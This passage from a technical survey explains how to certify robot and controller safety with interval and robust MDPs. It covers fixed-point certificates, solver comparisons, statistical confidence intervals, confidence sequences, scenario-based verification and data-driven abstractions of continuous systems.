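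x(s) ≥ max over p in U(s, π(s)) of Σ p(s′) x(s′),

where π is the policy. By the Knaster-Tarski theorem, a basic result about repeated updates that never reverse the order of their inputs, any list that passes this check is at least as large as the true failure probabilities. The checker doesn't need to know how the solver found the list.

For the stop policy, a certificate for the 2.5% limit assigns 0.025 to Normal, 0.25 to Degraded, 1 to failure and 0 to a safe end. The checker only has to confirm that 0.24 ≤ 0.25 and 0.10 × 0.25 ≤ 0.025. Raising a value can invalidate a certificate. If Degraded were assigned 0.3, Normal would need at least 0.03, which is above the 2.5% limit.

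Lower bounds, which can prove that a policy is unsafe, require more information. If two safe rooms connect only to each other, both could be assigned a failure probability of 1, since each value would justify the other. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a ranking function, which bounds each state's distance from the target. A finite distance proves that the target is reachable. For a lower bound on the highest probability that any policy achieves, the certificate may also include a policy that achieves at least that bound.

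Fixed-point certificates were developed for ordinary MDPs, with stochastic games left to future work. However, the upper-bound argument extends to interval MDPs because the checker can find nature's maximum with the greedy algorithm. The older Farkas certificate comes from linear programming. According to *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (2025), it proves a fixed bound for the starting state only, whereas a fixed-point certificate gives a bound for every state.

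Chatterjee and colleagues added certificates to Storm and proved their checker correct with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. For 396 of 447 test problems, at least one of their two main algorithms produced a certified solution. Standard interval iteration produced many invalid certificates because of rounding errors. The checks also helped find bugs in their own code. The checker usually took at most 30 seconds on models with up to about a million states. It only checks the finished MDP, so it would not detect an error in translating the engineer's description into that MDP.

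The solver itself can also be verified. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025) does this for ordinary MDPs and includes a proof that the stopping rule is sound.

### Solvers and their speed

Some earlier solvers turned a robust MDP into an explicit game in which nature chooses among the corners of each uncertainty set. If an action has 21 possible next states, each with a probability between 0.5/21 and 1.5/21, its uncertainty set has 3,879,876 corners. The solver by Meggendorfer and colleagues finds nature's best response directly in each update, without listing the corners. It accepts uncertainty sets defined by intervals, by other linear constraints, or as balls around a nominal distribution. In practice, it computes upper bounds by optimistic value iteration.

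The Java prototype ran on an ordinary computer with 16 GB of memory. On a 15 by 15 grid, it found the best long-run average reward in less than a second, while an earlier solver took 136 seconds. On 100 by 100 grids, the prototype needed at most 12 seconds, and the earlier solver had not finished after 15 minutes. The comparison somewhat favours the prototype, since the earlier solver was written in Python and needs a list of all corners as input.

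The comparison with PRISM is closer. Both programs computed total rewards on interval models:

| Model | States | Meggendorfer and colleagues | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| firewire | 46,878 | 78 s | 111 s |
| frozenlake | 22,500 | 52 s | 25 s |
| lake_swarm | 20,736 | 60 s | 68 s |
| brp | 217,155 | 88 s | 40 s |

The prototype computed two-sided bounds with a precision of 10⁻⁶, whereas PRISM stopped when its values no longer changed much. Computing these sound bounds took at most about twice as long as running PRISM on these models. The prototype also solved some models with over a million states in under a minute. It requires graph preservation when minimising a total reward, which includes minimising a failure probability.

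PRISM is probably the easiest of the established tools for interval models. With Normal as state 0, Degraded as 1 and failure as 3, the repair action is a single line:

`[repair] s=1 -> [0.1,0.3]:(s'=3) + [0.7,0.9]:(s'=0);`

According to PRISM's manual page *Uncertain Models*, a query for an interval MDP specifies how to choose the policy and, separately, how to choose the probabilities. Users can also make the width of an interval a constant in the model, which makes it easy to test how much uncertainty a policy can tolerate.

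In late 2024, Suilen and colleagues described Storm's support for interval MDPs as basic and slightly behind PRISM's, but its support for parametric MDPs as more advanced. IntervalMDP.jl, a newer Julia package, focuses on running value iteration in parallel. Meggendorfer and colleagues found that it ran out of memory while loading each of the four models in the table, probably because it stores every transition explicitly. They also note that its stopping rule, like PRISM's for interval models, is unsound. A safety proof that relies on interval results from PRISM or IntervalMDP.jl therefore needs a separate check of those results, for example with a certificate.

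These tools normally return a single policy, but a designer may want to leave some decisions to another controller, such as a learned one. Huynh, Parker and Feng (2025), in *Optimization-Based Robust Permissive Synthesis for Interval MDPs*, compute a permissive policy, which can allow several actions in a state and remains safe whichever one the controller takes. In the repair-or-stop example, a limit of 2.5% allows only stop, while 3.5% allows both actions.

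The method maximises the number of allowed actions with a mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables are yes-or-no decisions. In an aircraft collision-avoidance model, it kept more than 98% of the available actions at the states that offered a choice, while a single policy kept about 26%. Solving times depended heavily on the structure of the model. The method took as little as 3.2 seconds on an obstacle course with 113,036 states, where PRISM took 468 seconds to find a single policy, but at least 43 minutes on a vehicle-navigation model with only 567 states.

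## Learning transition intervals from data

The repair-or-stop robot came with ready-made intervals, but an engineer usually starts with counts of how often the robot took an action and what happened next. Four steps turn those counts into a bound on the probability of failure:

1. Choose a total error probability δ, such as 1%, and decide how much data to collect.
2. Run the system and count the transitions from each state and action.
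3. Divide δ among the unknown transition probabilities and compute a confidence interval for each one. If an interval's share is δ′, the data may put the true probability outside it with probability at most δ′.
4. Solve the resulting interval MDP for its worst case.

Suppose a laboratory can put the robot into any state and records the results below. Each test has only two outcomes, so an interval for the probability of one also determines the interval for the other. Dividing δ = 1% equally among the three resulting intervals gives each a third of a percent.

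| Event | Trials | Times observed | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal becomes Degraded | 10,000 | 750 | 0.057 to 0.093 |
| Repair fails | 500 | 100 | 0.120 to 0.280 |
| Stop fails | 10,000 | 2,300 | 0.212 to 0.248 |

The observed rates equal the midpoints of the earlier intervals, so repair again looks slightly safer than stop. In the worst case, the probability of failure is 0.028 for repair and 0.023 for stop, so only stop meets the 0.025 limit. Repair fails the check because there is less data about it. With 10,000 repair trials and the same failure rate, its worst-case probability would fall to 0.022 and it would pass too.

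### Why the guarantee carries over

Let m be the number of intervals, each with error probability at most δ/m. The probability that at least one of them misses its true value is at most the sum of the separate error probabilities, which is m × δ/m = δ. This step, called the union bound, does not require the errors to be independent. With probability at least 1 − δ, then, the true transition function P lies in the uncertainty set U. Whenever it does, every policy π satisfies

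Pr(π, P) ≤ max over P′ in U of Pr(π, P′).

The right-hand side is the bound the solver computes. Because the inequality holds for all policies at once, the engineer can use the same data to choose the policy and to certify it.

The result is a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee. The 99% describes the procedure, meaning that if many laboratories repeated the whole test, at most about one in a hundred would get a set that misses the true probabilities. The allowed chance of a miss, δ = 1%, adds to the failure limit. If the engineer deploys the robot only when the bound is at most 2.5%, the chance that the robot is deployed and then fails can be as high as 3.5%. A limit of one in a million would need a far smaller δ.

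### Hoeffding, Clopper-Pearson and Weissman

Hoeffding's inequality gives the simplest interval. If an outcome occurred in a fraction p̂ of n trials, the interval is

p̂ ± √( ln(2/δ′) / (2n) ).

For 1,000 transition probabilities and 99% joint confidence, δ′ is 0.00001. A half-width of 0.01 then requires ln(200,000) / (2 × 0.01²), or about 61,000 samples for each state-action pair. A model with 250 states, two actions per state and two possible next states per action has 1,000 transition probabilities and 500 state-action pairs, so it needs about 30 million samples in total. Halving the half-width would quadruple the total. Estimating ten times as many probabilities would raise the number per pair by only 19%, because δ′ appears inside a logarithm.

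For the same reason, dividing δ wastefully requires fewer extra samples than one might expect. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) divides it among all combinations of a state, an action and a next state, including impossible ones. The example has 125,000 of these combinations, so the number of samples needed rises from 61,000 to 85,000. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) leaves transitions that are certain to happen out of the division.

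Hoeffding's interval has the same width whether an outcome is common or rare. The Clopper-Pearson interval uses the exact probabilities of the possible counts. If the outcome occurred k times, the upper end is the value of p at which k or fewer occurrences would have probability δ′/2. The lower end is the value at which k or more would have that probability. For an outcome seen in about 2% of trials, a total width of 0.02 takes about 4,000 samples with Clopper-Pearson, compared with 61,000 with Hoeffding.

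Weissman's bound covers the whole distribution with one L1 ball. For K possible outcomes, the true distribution p satisfies

Σ |p(x) − p̂(x)| ≤ √( 2 ln((2^K − 2)/δ′) / n )

with probability at least 1 − δ′.

The robot that ends a step normal, degraded or failed, with later failure chances of 0, 0.2 and 1, shows how the three compare. Suppose 1,000 steps gave 900 normal, 80 degraded and 20 failed outcomes. The observed rates give a failure chance of 0.036. At 99% joint confidence for the three outcomes, the bounds are:

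| Method | Range for "failed" | Worst-case chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0 to 0.077 | 0.093 |
| Weissman | 0 to 0.077 | 0.093 |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.009 to 0.037 | 0.056 |

The first two rows agree because the two methods define the same set when there are three outcomes. With 20 outcomes, Weissman's bound needs 2.2 times as many samples as Hoeffding's to limit the error for a single outcome as tightly. It can still give a lower worst-case probability of danger when many outcomes are dangerous, because it limits their combined error, while separate intervals allow all of their probabilities to rise together.

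*What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) recommends estimating a transition probability p with either the Clopper-Pearson interval or the Wilson score interval with a continuity correction. The two are about equally good overall, but Clopper-Pearson is narrower when p is near 0 or 1, where failure probabilities usually lie. The paper warns that several popular intervals, including the uncorrected Wilson interval, reach the stated confidence only on average over the possible values of p, while a safety proof needs that confidence for every value.

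### How many trials rule out a rare failure

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To exclude every rate above p with error probability δ, the engineer needs

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p).

Showing with 99% confidence that a failure rate is below one in a million takes about 4.6 million trials without a failure. A robot that makes 100 test trips a day would need 126 years to complete them. Hoeffding's inequality would require about 2.3 trillion trials, so a poor choice of bound can make an already hard test impractical. For very rare failures, even a good bound can't make up for missing trials, so the engineer usually needs other evidence, such as a physical limit on speed.

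### Statistical model checking

Statistical model checking means sampling a system and computing a bound from the results. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) made it practical for MDPs that may run indefinitely. Its algorithm alternates between simulating the system and computing lower and upper bounds on the probability of reaching a target. If the bounds are too far apart, it collects more data, concentrating on actions that look best under the current bounds.

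In one of their examples, five trials are enough to give a useful bound. An action leads either to the target or to a dead end, and in the trials it reached the target once and the dead end four times. With an error probability of 0.1, the one-sided Hoeffding margin is 0.48, so the probability of the dead end is at least 0.8 − 0.48 = 0.32, and the probability of reaching the target is at most 0.68. An earlier algorithm would have needed more than a billion steps to change its bound at all.

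The method ran for 30 minutes on each of 16 test problems. Given the number of next states for each action, it brought the gap between the bounds below 0.01 on 15 of them. Given only a minimum size for the transition probabilities, it brought the gap below 0.1 on just six, and on five the gap stayed at 1, meaning the bounds gave no information. These results may be somewhat too good, because researchers later found that the program did not divide the error probability properly.

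Meggendorfer and colleagues then reduced the number of samples needed by a factor of 1.2 to 1.44 by replacing Hoeffding's interval. They saved more samples by using the structure of the model. For example, if only one action leads to a state, the program can estimate the probability of passing straight through that state instead of estimating two probabilities and multiplying them. It can also skip states from which failure is certain or impossible.

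Together, the improvements matched the old method's precision with between 2 and 134 times fewer samples. In one model of a network protocol, they needed 455 samples where the old method needed 61,140. But the old method was sometimes very imprecise. On a wireless network model, its bounds were 0.91 apart, so matching them with 14 times fewer samples still gives almost no information about the system.

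Knowing which parts of a system act independently can also reduce the number of probabilities to estimate. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) learns a separate distribution for each component of the state. Ten independent on-off components have 1,024 joint states, but only ten probabilities to estimate for each action. The resulting PAC guarantee depends on the components actually being independent.

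### Looking at the data before testing is over

Suppose the engineer plans 4.6 million trials, sees a failure, and decides to continue. With one failure, the one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound excludes rates above one in a million after 6.6 million trials. Each test is valid if the engineer chooses it in advance, but using the second as a backup for the first is not. A robot whose true failure rate is exactly one in a million passes the first test 1% of the time, and passes at least one of the two 1.6% of the time. If the engineer extends the trials to 8.4 million after a second failure, the robot's chance of passing rises to about 2%. With unlimited extensions, it is certain to pass eventually.

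*Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) reports that most published algorithms that repeat sampling and solving make this mistake in their proofs, using the full error probability in every round and stopping when the bounds look narrow enough. Kueffner and colleagues could not find a program based on Hoeffding's inequality that failed reliably in practice, probably because that bound is so loose that its intervals usually contain the true value despite the mistake, a protection that tighter intervals provide less of.

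Ashok and colleagues avoid the problem, at least on paper, by giving half of δ to the first round, a quarter to the second, and so on. A confidence sequence is usually more economical. An ordinary interval Iₙ satisfies

Pr(p is in Iₙ) ≥ 1 − δ for each n,

while a confidence sequence satisfies

Pr(p is in Iₙ for every n) ≥ 1 − δ.

The engineer can therefore check after every trial and stop at any time.

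One way to build such a sequence is to bet against each candidate value q. The bettor starts with one euro and, before each trial, uses the earlier data to assign a probability to each possible outcome. After the trial, the money is multiplied by the probability the bettor assigned to the actual outcome, divided by that outcome's probability under q. If q is the true value, these bets are fair, and by Ville's inequality the chance that the money ever reaches 1/δ euros is at most δ. The method discards every q for which the money reaches 1/δ euros, and the remaining values form the interval.

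This freedom requires more trials. If the bettor starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely, excluding a rate of one in a million takes about 21.5 million failure-free trials instead of 4.6 million. A starting guess that favours low rates would reduce the number.

Confidence sequences also allow the algorithm to choose where to sample as it runs. Kueffner and colleagues divide δ once among the state-action pairs, maintain a confidence sequence for each pair, and update the bounds as samples arrive. Their best method tests the expected value of the next state without estimating each transition probability. On average it needed 1.3 times as many samples as whichever method was best on each model. The 2019 method, with its bug corrected, needed 50 times as many.

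If nobody fixed the number of trials in advance and testing ended just as the bound met the limit, the bound needs to come from a confidence sequence. Computing several kinds of interval and reporting the narrowest also makes it more likely that the reported interval misses the true value. With three 99% intervals, that chance can be as high as 3%.

### Bayesian intervals

Bayesian methods start from a prior, a probability distribution over the unknown transition probability. Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model, published in 1996, uses a whole set of priors. Each behaves like s imaginary earlier observations, and the set allows every way of dividing these among the outcomes. After k occurrences in n trials, the estimated probability of the outcome lies between

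k/(n + s) and (k + s)/(n + s).

Before any data are observed, the interval runs from 0 to 1. With s = 2, a common choice, 20 failures in 1,000 trials give an interval from 0.0200 to 0.0220. This interval is narrow because it shows only how much the estimate depends on the prior and leaves out most of the sampling error. If the true rate is 0.02, an interval from 1,000 trials contains it only about 18% of the time.

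Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, start from an interval for each transition probability and two strengths, which say how many observations the interval should count for. Suppose the prior interval for a failure is 0.05 to 0.10, with strengths of 50 and 100. If 8 of 100 trials fail, the data agree with the prior, and the method uses the higher strength:

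(100 × 0.05 + 8)/200 = 0.065 and (100 × 0.10 + 8)/200 = 0.09.

If 30 trials fail, the data conflict with the prior, so the method uses the lower strength. This makes the interval move faster, to between 0.217 and 0.233. It still doesn't contain the observed rate of 0.30, and would need more data to do so.

In their experiments, this method was the first to find the best policy on every problem. Its predictions of worst-case performance were usually but not always cautious. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that, like PAC intervals, such intervals converge to the true probabilities with unlimited data, but they carry no guarantee with finite data.

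Suilen and colleagues offer PAC intervals as an alternative, but their printed formula divides the interval's half-width by the number of transitions, when it should divide the error probability by that number. With 1,000 transitions, the printed formula gives intervals more than a thousand times too narrow.

Priors are most attractive for events that have never happened. In *Bayesian learning for the robust verification of autonomous robots*, Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues (2024) simulated an underwater robot that inspects and cleans the mooring chains of floating wind turbines. For one-off events, such as catastrophic damage, the engineer supplies only partial knowledge of the prior, and their method bounds the estimated rate. For repeated events, such as failed cleaning attempts, the method updates a set of priors.

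Before each attempt, the robot checks that its plan keeps the probability of mission failure at or below 5% and the expected energy use within the remaining battery charge. At the third chain, all eight plans passed at first, seven passed after one failed attempt, and only five passed after two. The robot chose a plan that skipped a later chain, and its third attempt succeeded. This is a sensible way to adapt during a mission, but the intervals describe estimated rates under the chosen priors and are not guaranteed to contain the true rates in 99% of missions.

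The width of an interval doesn't reveal which kind it is. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the methods give these ranges for the failure rate, with δ = 1% where it applies:

| Method | Range | Coverage guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0 to 0.051 | Yes, if the number of trials is fixed in advance |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0 to 0.0053 | Yes, if the number of trials is fixed in advance |
| Confidence sequence (betting, all rates equally likely at first) | 0 to 0.0114 | Yes, at every number of trials |
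| Imprecise Dirichlet model, s = 2 | 0 to 0.0020 | No |
| Updated intervals (prior 0.0001 to 0.9999, strengths 5 and 10) | Almost 0 to 0.0050 | No |

### Unseen transitions, dependent samples and drift

A coverage guarantee also fails unless the data are independent draws from one fixed distribution over known outcomes. An untried action is easy to handle, because each of its transition probabilities gets the interval from 0 to 1. An outcome missing from the model's list is worse, because the verifier treats it as impossible. If every real transition has a probability of at least 0.001, about 11,500 samples of an action will miss any given outcome with probability at most about 0.00001. Without such a minimum, no finite amount of data can rule out a missing transition, and one missing transition can change the probability of eventual failure from 0 to 1.

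New outcomes that keep appearing late in a test are a warning that others may remain unseen. A rule that I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing estimates the chance that the next sample will be a new outcome. If 12 of 1,000 samples are outcomes seen only once, that chance is about 1.2%.

Samples become dependent when the state omits a variable that affects transitions. Suppose a robot slips on 1% of steps on dry days and 9% on wet days, and one day in five is wet. Its long-run slip rate is 2.6%. An engineer records 1,000 steps on each of ten days, and all ten happen to be dry, which has a chance of about 11%. With 100 slips in 10,000 steps, the 99% Clopper-Pearson interval runs from 0.8% to 1.3%. It misses the true rate because it assumes the steps are independent, while the test sampled the weather only ten times.

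The usual sign that a robot's transitions depend on something missing from the state, such as the floor's condition, is that failures cluster or that rates differ between days by more than chance would explain. The engineer can add the floor's condition to the state if the robot can observe it, or treat each day as one sample. Kueffner and colleagues point out that their methods, and the others they review, don't apply if the state is only partly visible. To account for differences between whole deployments, such as one warehouse and the next, the engineer needs a model of how the parameters vary.

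Drift means that the probabilities themselves change. Suppose a robot fails on 1% of 9,000 trials, then a part wears out and it fails on 5% of the next 1,000. The pooled data give a 99% interval of 1.1% to 1.7%, well below the current rate. The last 1,000 trials alone give an interval of about 3.4% to 7%. Comparing old and recent data can reveal the change, but only after it has happened.

Suilen and colleagues tested how learned intervals handle drift in the transition probabilities, using a chain of 30 states where one action usually moves forward and another usually returns to the start. After between 100 and 100,000 runs, they swapped the two actions' probabilities. Only their interval-updating method, with a cap on the weight of old data, led to the best policy both before and after the swap. A lower cap made the method adapt faster but converge more slowly while the probabilities stayed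 the same. They left PAC intervals out of this experiment because the PAC guarantee is meaningless once the distribution changes. To keep a guarantee under drift, the engineer needs separate evidence of how far the probabilities can move and has to widen the intervals by that amount.

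## Learning sets for varying environments and continuous systems

The slipping robot's 10,000 test steps covered only ten days, all of them dry. To learn about the next day, the engineer has to treat each day as one sample from a population of days. The same applies to warehouses and batches of motors, because each deployment uses the same warehouse and the same batch throughout.

### Sampling whole environments

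An uncertain parametric MDP is a parametric MDP with a probability distribution over its parameters, such as the strength and direction of the wind. The engineer must be able to draw independent samples from this distribution, but doesn't need to know the distribution itself. Each sample turns the model into an ordinary MDP, for which a solver can compute the failure probability.

The scenario approach comes from control engineering. The engineer solves N sampled environments and reports the highest failure probability among them, τ. A new environment may be worse than τ, but with confidence 1 − β the chance of that is at most ε, provided that

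(1 − ε)^N ≤ β.

The bound holds if at least one of the N samples comes from the worst share ε of environments in the population, because then no more than a share ε can be worse than τ. It fails only if every sample comes from outside this group, which has probability (1 − ε)^N. With ε and β both at 0.01, N must be at least ln 0.01 / ln 0.99, or 458.2, so the engineer needs 459 environments. This is the earlier formula for trials without a failure, with environments in place of trials.

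Even an engineer who knew the exact slip rate on each of the ten dry days could conclude, with 99% confidence, only that at most 37% of days are worse than all ten. That conclusion is true, since 20% of days are wet.

The two percentages in a scenario guarantee are easy to confuse. Suppose the highest failure probability in 459 sampled warehouses is 2%. There is then at most a 1% chance that the robot's failure probability in a new warehouse exceeds 2%, but the guarantee doesn't limit by how much. The overall chance of failure on a mission in a new warehouse is therefore at most 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.02, or about 3%. There is also up to a 1% chance that the 459 warehouses were an unlucky sample, in which case these bounds may not hold.

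In *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain Parametric MDPs*, Badings, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2021) applied the approach to a drone carrying a payload through a valley with obstacles. Their model has about 10,000 states and 900 parameters for the weather in different zones. The drone must reach its target safely with a probability of at least 90%. They sampled 5,000 weather conditions and concluded with 99.99% confidence that the drone can meet this requirement on at least 90.6% of days if all conditions are equally likely. If the wind blows more often towards the north or west, the figure falls to about 77%. The analysis took under ten minutes.

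The simple formula no longer applies here because the 90% requirement was set in advance and some samples violated it. Badings and colleagues use a more conservative formula. If 20 of 100 sampled environments violate the requirement, their formula gives 90% confidence that at least 65.4% of the population meets it. The one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound is also valid for a requirement set in advance, and it gives about 74%.

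The number of samples needed does not depend on the size of the model, although a larger model usually takes longer to solve for each sample. With 25,000 samples, the method put the share of acceptable parameter values between 29.0% and 32.4% for a protocol with 272 states. For one with 8.4 million states, the range was hardly wider, at 42.0% to 45.6%. Each of these bounds holds with 99.99% confidence.

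### One policy for environments nobody has seen

The drone result allows a different policy for each day. An operator who can't measure the weather before take-off needs one policy for all days. *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (Rickard, Abate and Margellos, 2023) extended the scenario approach to this case, but the method needs the exact transition probabilities of every sampled environment. The engineer usually has to estimate those probabilities as well.

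Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024) handle both kinds of uncertainty in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*. They train a policy on one group of sampled environments and verify it on a second group. For each environment in the second group, they estimate transition intervals from recorded runs and compute the policy's worst-case performance in the resulting interval MDP. The lowest of these values is the certified performance.

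A scenario bound of this kind covers only a policy chosen without looking at the second group of samples, which is used for verification. The guarantee from intervals for a single MDP does not have this restriction.

In the experiments, each interval MDP contained the true environment with 99.99% confidence. With 300 verification environments, the chance that every interval MDP is correct is about 97%, which is too low for an overall confidence of 99%. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore allow for a few incorrect ones and count them as violations. This raises the bound on the share of worse environments to 2.7%, compared with 1.5% if the exact probabilities were available.

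| Benchmark | States | True lowest success probability in the verification group | Certified | Bound on share of worse environments | Share observed in 1,000 new environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | 4,096 | 0.711 | 0.710 | 2.7% | 0.3% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 303 | 0.595 | 0.590 | 2.7% | 0.4% |
| Semi-autonomous vehicle | 411 | 0.785 | 0.777 | 2.7% | 0.4% |

The certified values are close to the true ones, but only because the method processed a million runs in each environment. The engineer can certify higher performance by leaving out the worst few environments. For the drone, leaving out the ten worst raises the bound on the share of environments where performance falls below the certified value to 7.5%, and the observed share to 5.7%.

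A newer method, from *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Schnitzer, Jackermeier et al., 2026), runs the finished policy many times in each sampled environment and computes a lower confidence bound on its performance there, without building interval MDPs. It then combines the bounds much as before. Because it doesn't estimate individual transitions, it also works for simulated walking robots with continuous states and varying mass and size. On a small grid where the agent must cross one of two slippery bridges, the new bounds were tighter than those from interval MDPs with the same data. The gap grew on a larger grid, because the older method must divide its error probability among more transitions.

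Finite runs can show that a robot usually reaches its charger without an accident, or that it rarely fails within 1,000 steps. However, they can't show that it will never fail, since any run might have failed one step after the recording stopped. An interval MDP can sometimes prove that the robot will never fail, because it models what happens after the recorded steps.

### Dividing a continuous space into cells

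Positions and speeds vary continuously, so an engineer can't list every state. The usual solution is an abstraction, which divides the space into cells and treats each cell as one state of an interval MDP. The intervals are then necessary even if the engineer knows the system exactly.

Suppose a robot is somewhere between 3 and 4 metres along a corridor, with a ledge at 5 metres. It drives 1 metre forward, with an error equally likely to be any value from −0.5 to 0.5 metres. From 3.5 metres or less it can't reach the ledge, but from just under 4 metres it goes over the ledge with a probability of almost 0.5. A single cell from 3 to 4 metres therefore gets a probability interval from 0 to 0.5. With cells 0.1 metres wide, the first five get a probability of 0, the next gets 0 to 0.1, and the last gets 0.4 to 0.5.

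The main condition for the guarantee to hold for the real robot is that, for every exact position in a cell and every action, the true distribution over next cells belongs to that cell's uncertainty set. Nature can then choose the robot's true distribution at each step, so the real robot can't do worse than nature's worst case. This argument requires dynamic uncertainty, because the robot may enter the same cell at a different point each time.

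The cells also have to follow the specification's boundaries between safe and unsafe positions. If a cell contained both, the verifier couldn't determine whether a robot in it had failed. The grid covers only a limited region, so the engineer normally counts leaving that region as a failure.

### Learning the cells' intervals from data

*Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions* (2023) addresses systems whose dynamics are known but whose noise distribution is not. It applies the scenario approach to noise samples to bound each transition probability in an interval MDP. Its benchmarks include interval MDPs with hundreds of millions of transitions.

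If the equations of motion are also unknown, samples alone are not enough, because they only cover the points they started from. The usual extra assumption is a Lipschitz bound, a number L such that moving the starting point by a distance d moves the end point by at most L × d under the same noise. In the corridor example, L is 1.

Suppose one recorded run starts at 3.2 metres and ends at 4.3. If the robot had started elsewhere in the cell from 3 to 4 metres, the same error could have put it up to 0.8 metres from that end point, between 3.5 and 5.1 metres, so this run counts as a possible fall. If the starting cell is 0.1 metres wide, from 3.2 to 3.3, the range shrinks to between 4.2 and 4.4 metres, and the run no longer counts as a possible fall.

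The program computes such a range for every sample. It bounds the probability of moving to a given cell by counting the ranges that lie entirely inside that cell and the ranges that touch it. If 600 of 1,000 lie inside and 850 touch it, the probability is roughly between 0.60 and 0.85, and a Clopper-Pearson margin at each end accounts for sampling error. More samples shrink the margins but don't close the gap between 0.60 and 0.85. That requires smaller cells or a smaller L.

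*Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (2025) builds abstractions from noisy records of states, inputs and next states, without measuring the noise itself. *DARSY* (Badings, Gracia and colleagues, 2026) provides a general tool for such systems. The tool needs a Lipschitz bound and a simulator that can restart from any chosen state. In one example, a motor has to bring a pendulum close to a target angle at low speed. The tool divides the angle and the speed into 200 ranges each, which makes 40,000 cells. The motor has three settings, so taking 1,000 samples for each combination of cell and setting would require 120 million simulated steps.

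Each cell that no sample reaches still gets a small positive upper bound on its probability, and these bounds add up. With a bound of 0.5% per cell, nature could move half of the probability into 100 dangerous cells that the pendulum never visits. DARSY therefore uses a first batch of samples to find the region where the system lands. A second, independent batch supplies the intervals for cells in that region, and any remaining probability goes to a single state that counts as failure.

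The tool can also group neighbouring cells into blocks and bound the probability of reaching each block. A sample's range that crosses the border between two cells lies inside neither, but it may lie inside a block that contains both. The extra bounds can therefore rule out transition probabilities that the bounds on single cells would allow. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (2025), which assumes a known model, lets the groups overlap and adds a second kind of abstraction that is at least as tight as an interval MDP and takes about as much computation to solve.

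DARSY returns a policy and a lower bound on the policy's probability of success, which holds with the chosen confidence. Value iteration starts from a success probability of zero, so stopping early can only make the bound too low. A stopping rule that was unsound for failure probabilities therefore still gives a valid bound here, apart from rounding errors.

Each new dimension of the state multiplies the number of cells. Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems*, reduce the number of intervals needed by learning a separate set for each coordinate. Dividing each of four dimensions into 20 ranges gives 160,000 cells. Bounding the probability of every move between two cells then takes about 51 billion numbers for each action, while bounding each coordinate separately takes about 26 million. On five systems, including a pendulum and a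 four-dimensional robot, their method raised the certified probability of success by up to 25 percentage points over an ordinary interval MDP built from the same data, and used up to 23 times less memory.

These gains depend on the noise in each coordinate being independent. A gust that pushes a drone sideways and downwards at once breaks this assumption, and the bound may then be wrong. The Lipschitz assumption can also fail. A robot that either clears a kerb or hits it can end up in very different places from almost the same start, so there may be no reasonable value of L. Recorded data can suggest a value, but can't establish it without further assumptions about how smoothly the system behaves.

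### Reachability with probability boxes

Some systems are predictable once we know their starting state. Space debris, for example, follows the laws of motion closely, but its current position and speed may be uncertain. In *Verified propagation of imprecise probabilities in non-linear ODEs*, Gray, Forets and colleagues (2024) describe the starting state with p-boxes and compute bounds on the probability of failure without building an interval MDP.

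Their method first replaces the p-boxes with a finite collection of overlapping boxes of starting states, each with a probability mass. Reachability analysis then encloses every state the system can reach from each box. As with a belief function, the lower bound on the probability of failure is the total mass of the boxes that certainly lead to failure, and the upper bound is the total mass of those that might.

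For example, a robot loses power 1 metre from a wall and slows by 2 metres per second every second. It hits the wall if it was moving faster than 2 metres per second when it lost power.

| Speed when power fails (m/s) | Mass | Stopping distance (m) | Hits the wall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 to 1.6 | 0.70 | 0.25 to 0.64 | No |
| 1.5 to 1.9 | 0.25 | 0.56 to 0.90 | No |
| 1.8 to 2.2 | 0.04 | 0.81 to 1.21 | Possibly |
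| 2.1 to 2.4 | 0.01 | 1.10 to 1.44 | Yes |

The probability of a collision is between 0.01 and 0.05. Reachability analysis without the probability masses could only have shown that a collision is possible. Simulation would have to try many distributions as well as many starting speeds, and would give only a statistical guarantee.

Gray and colleagues also describe how a single distribution can mislead in satellite tracking. When measurements get worse, a precise distribution spreads out and less of its probability falls on a collision, so poor data can lower the calculated risk. With a p-box, poorer data can widen the range of possible risks instead.

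The method assumes that nothing random happens after the start, so it doesn't suit a drone in changing wind. It also requires the engineer to know how the uncertain starting quantities depend on each other.

### When deployment differs from training

All the guarantees derived from samples assume that the samples come from the system or population in which the AI system will operate. But conditions may change, for example if next year is windier than last year. Schnitzer and colleagues leave such shifts to future work.

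A Wasserstein ball can cover a limited shift. Suppose the training population has distribution P, and the deployment population has some distribution Q within Wasserstein distance r of it. If the failure probability v changes by at most L for each unit of distance between environments, then

E_Q[v] ≤ E_P[v] + L × r.

For example, suppose a drone fails on 1% of missions in the training population, and each extra metre per second of wind adds at most 0.5 percentage points to the failure rate. With a radius of 1 metre per second, the certified upper bound on the average failure rate is 1.5%. Because the engineer knows the training population only from samples, the radius also has to cover the sampling error.

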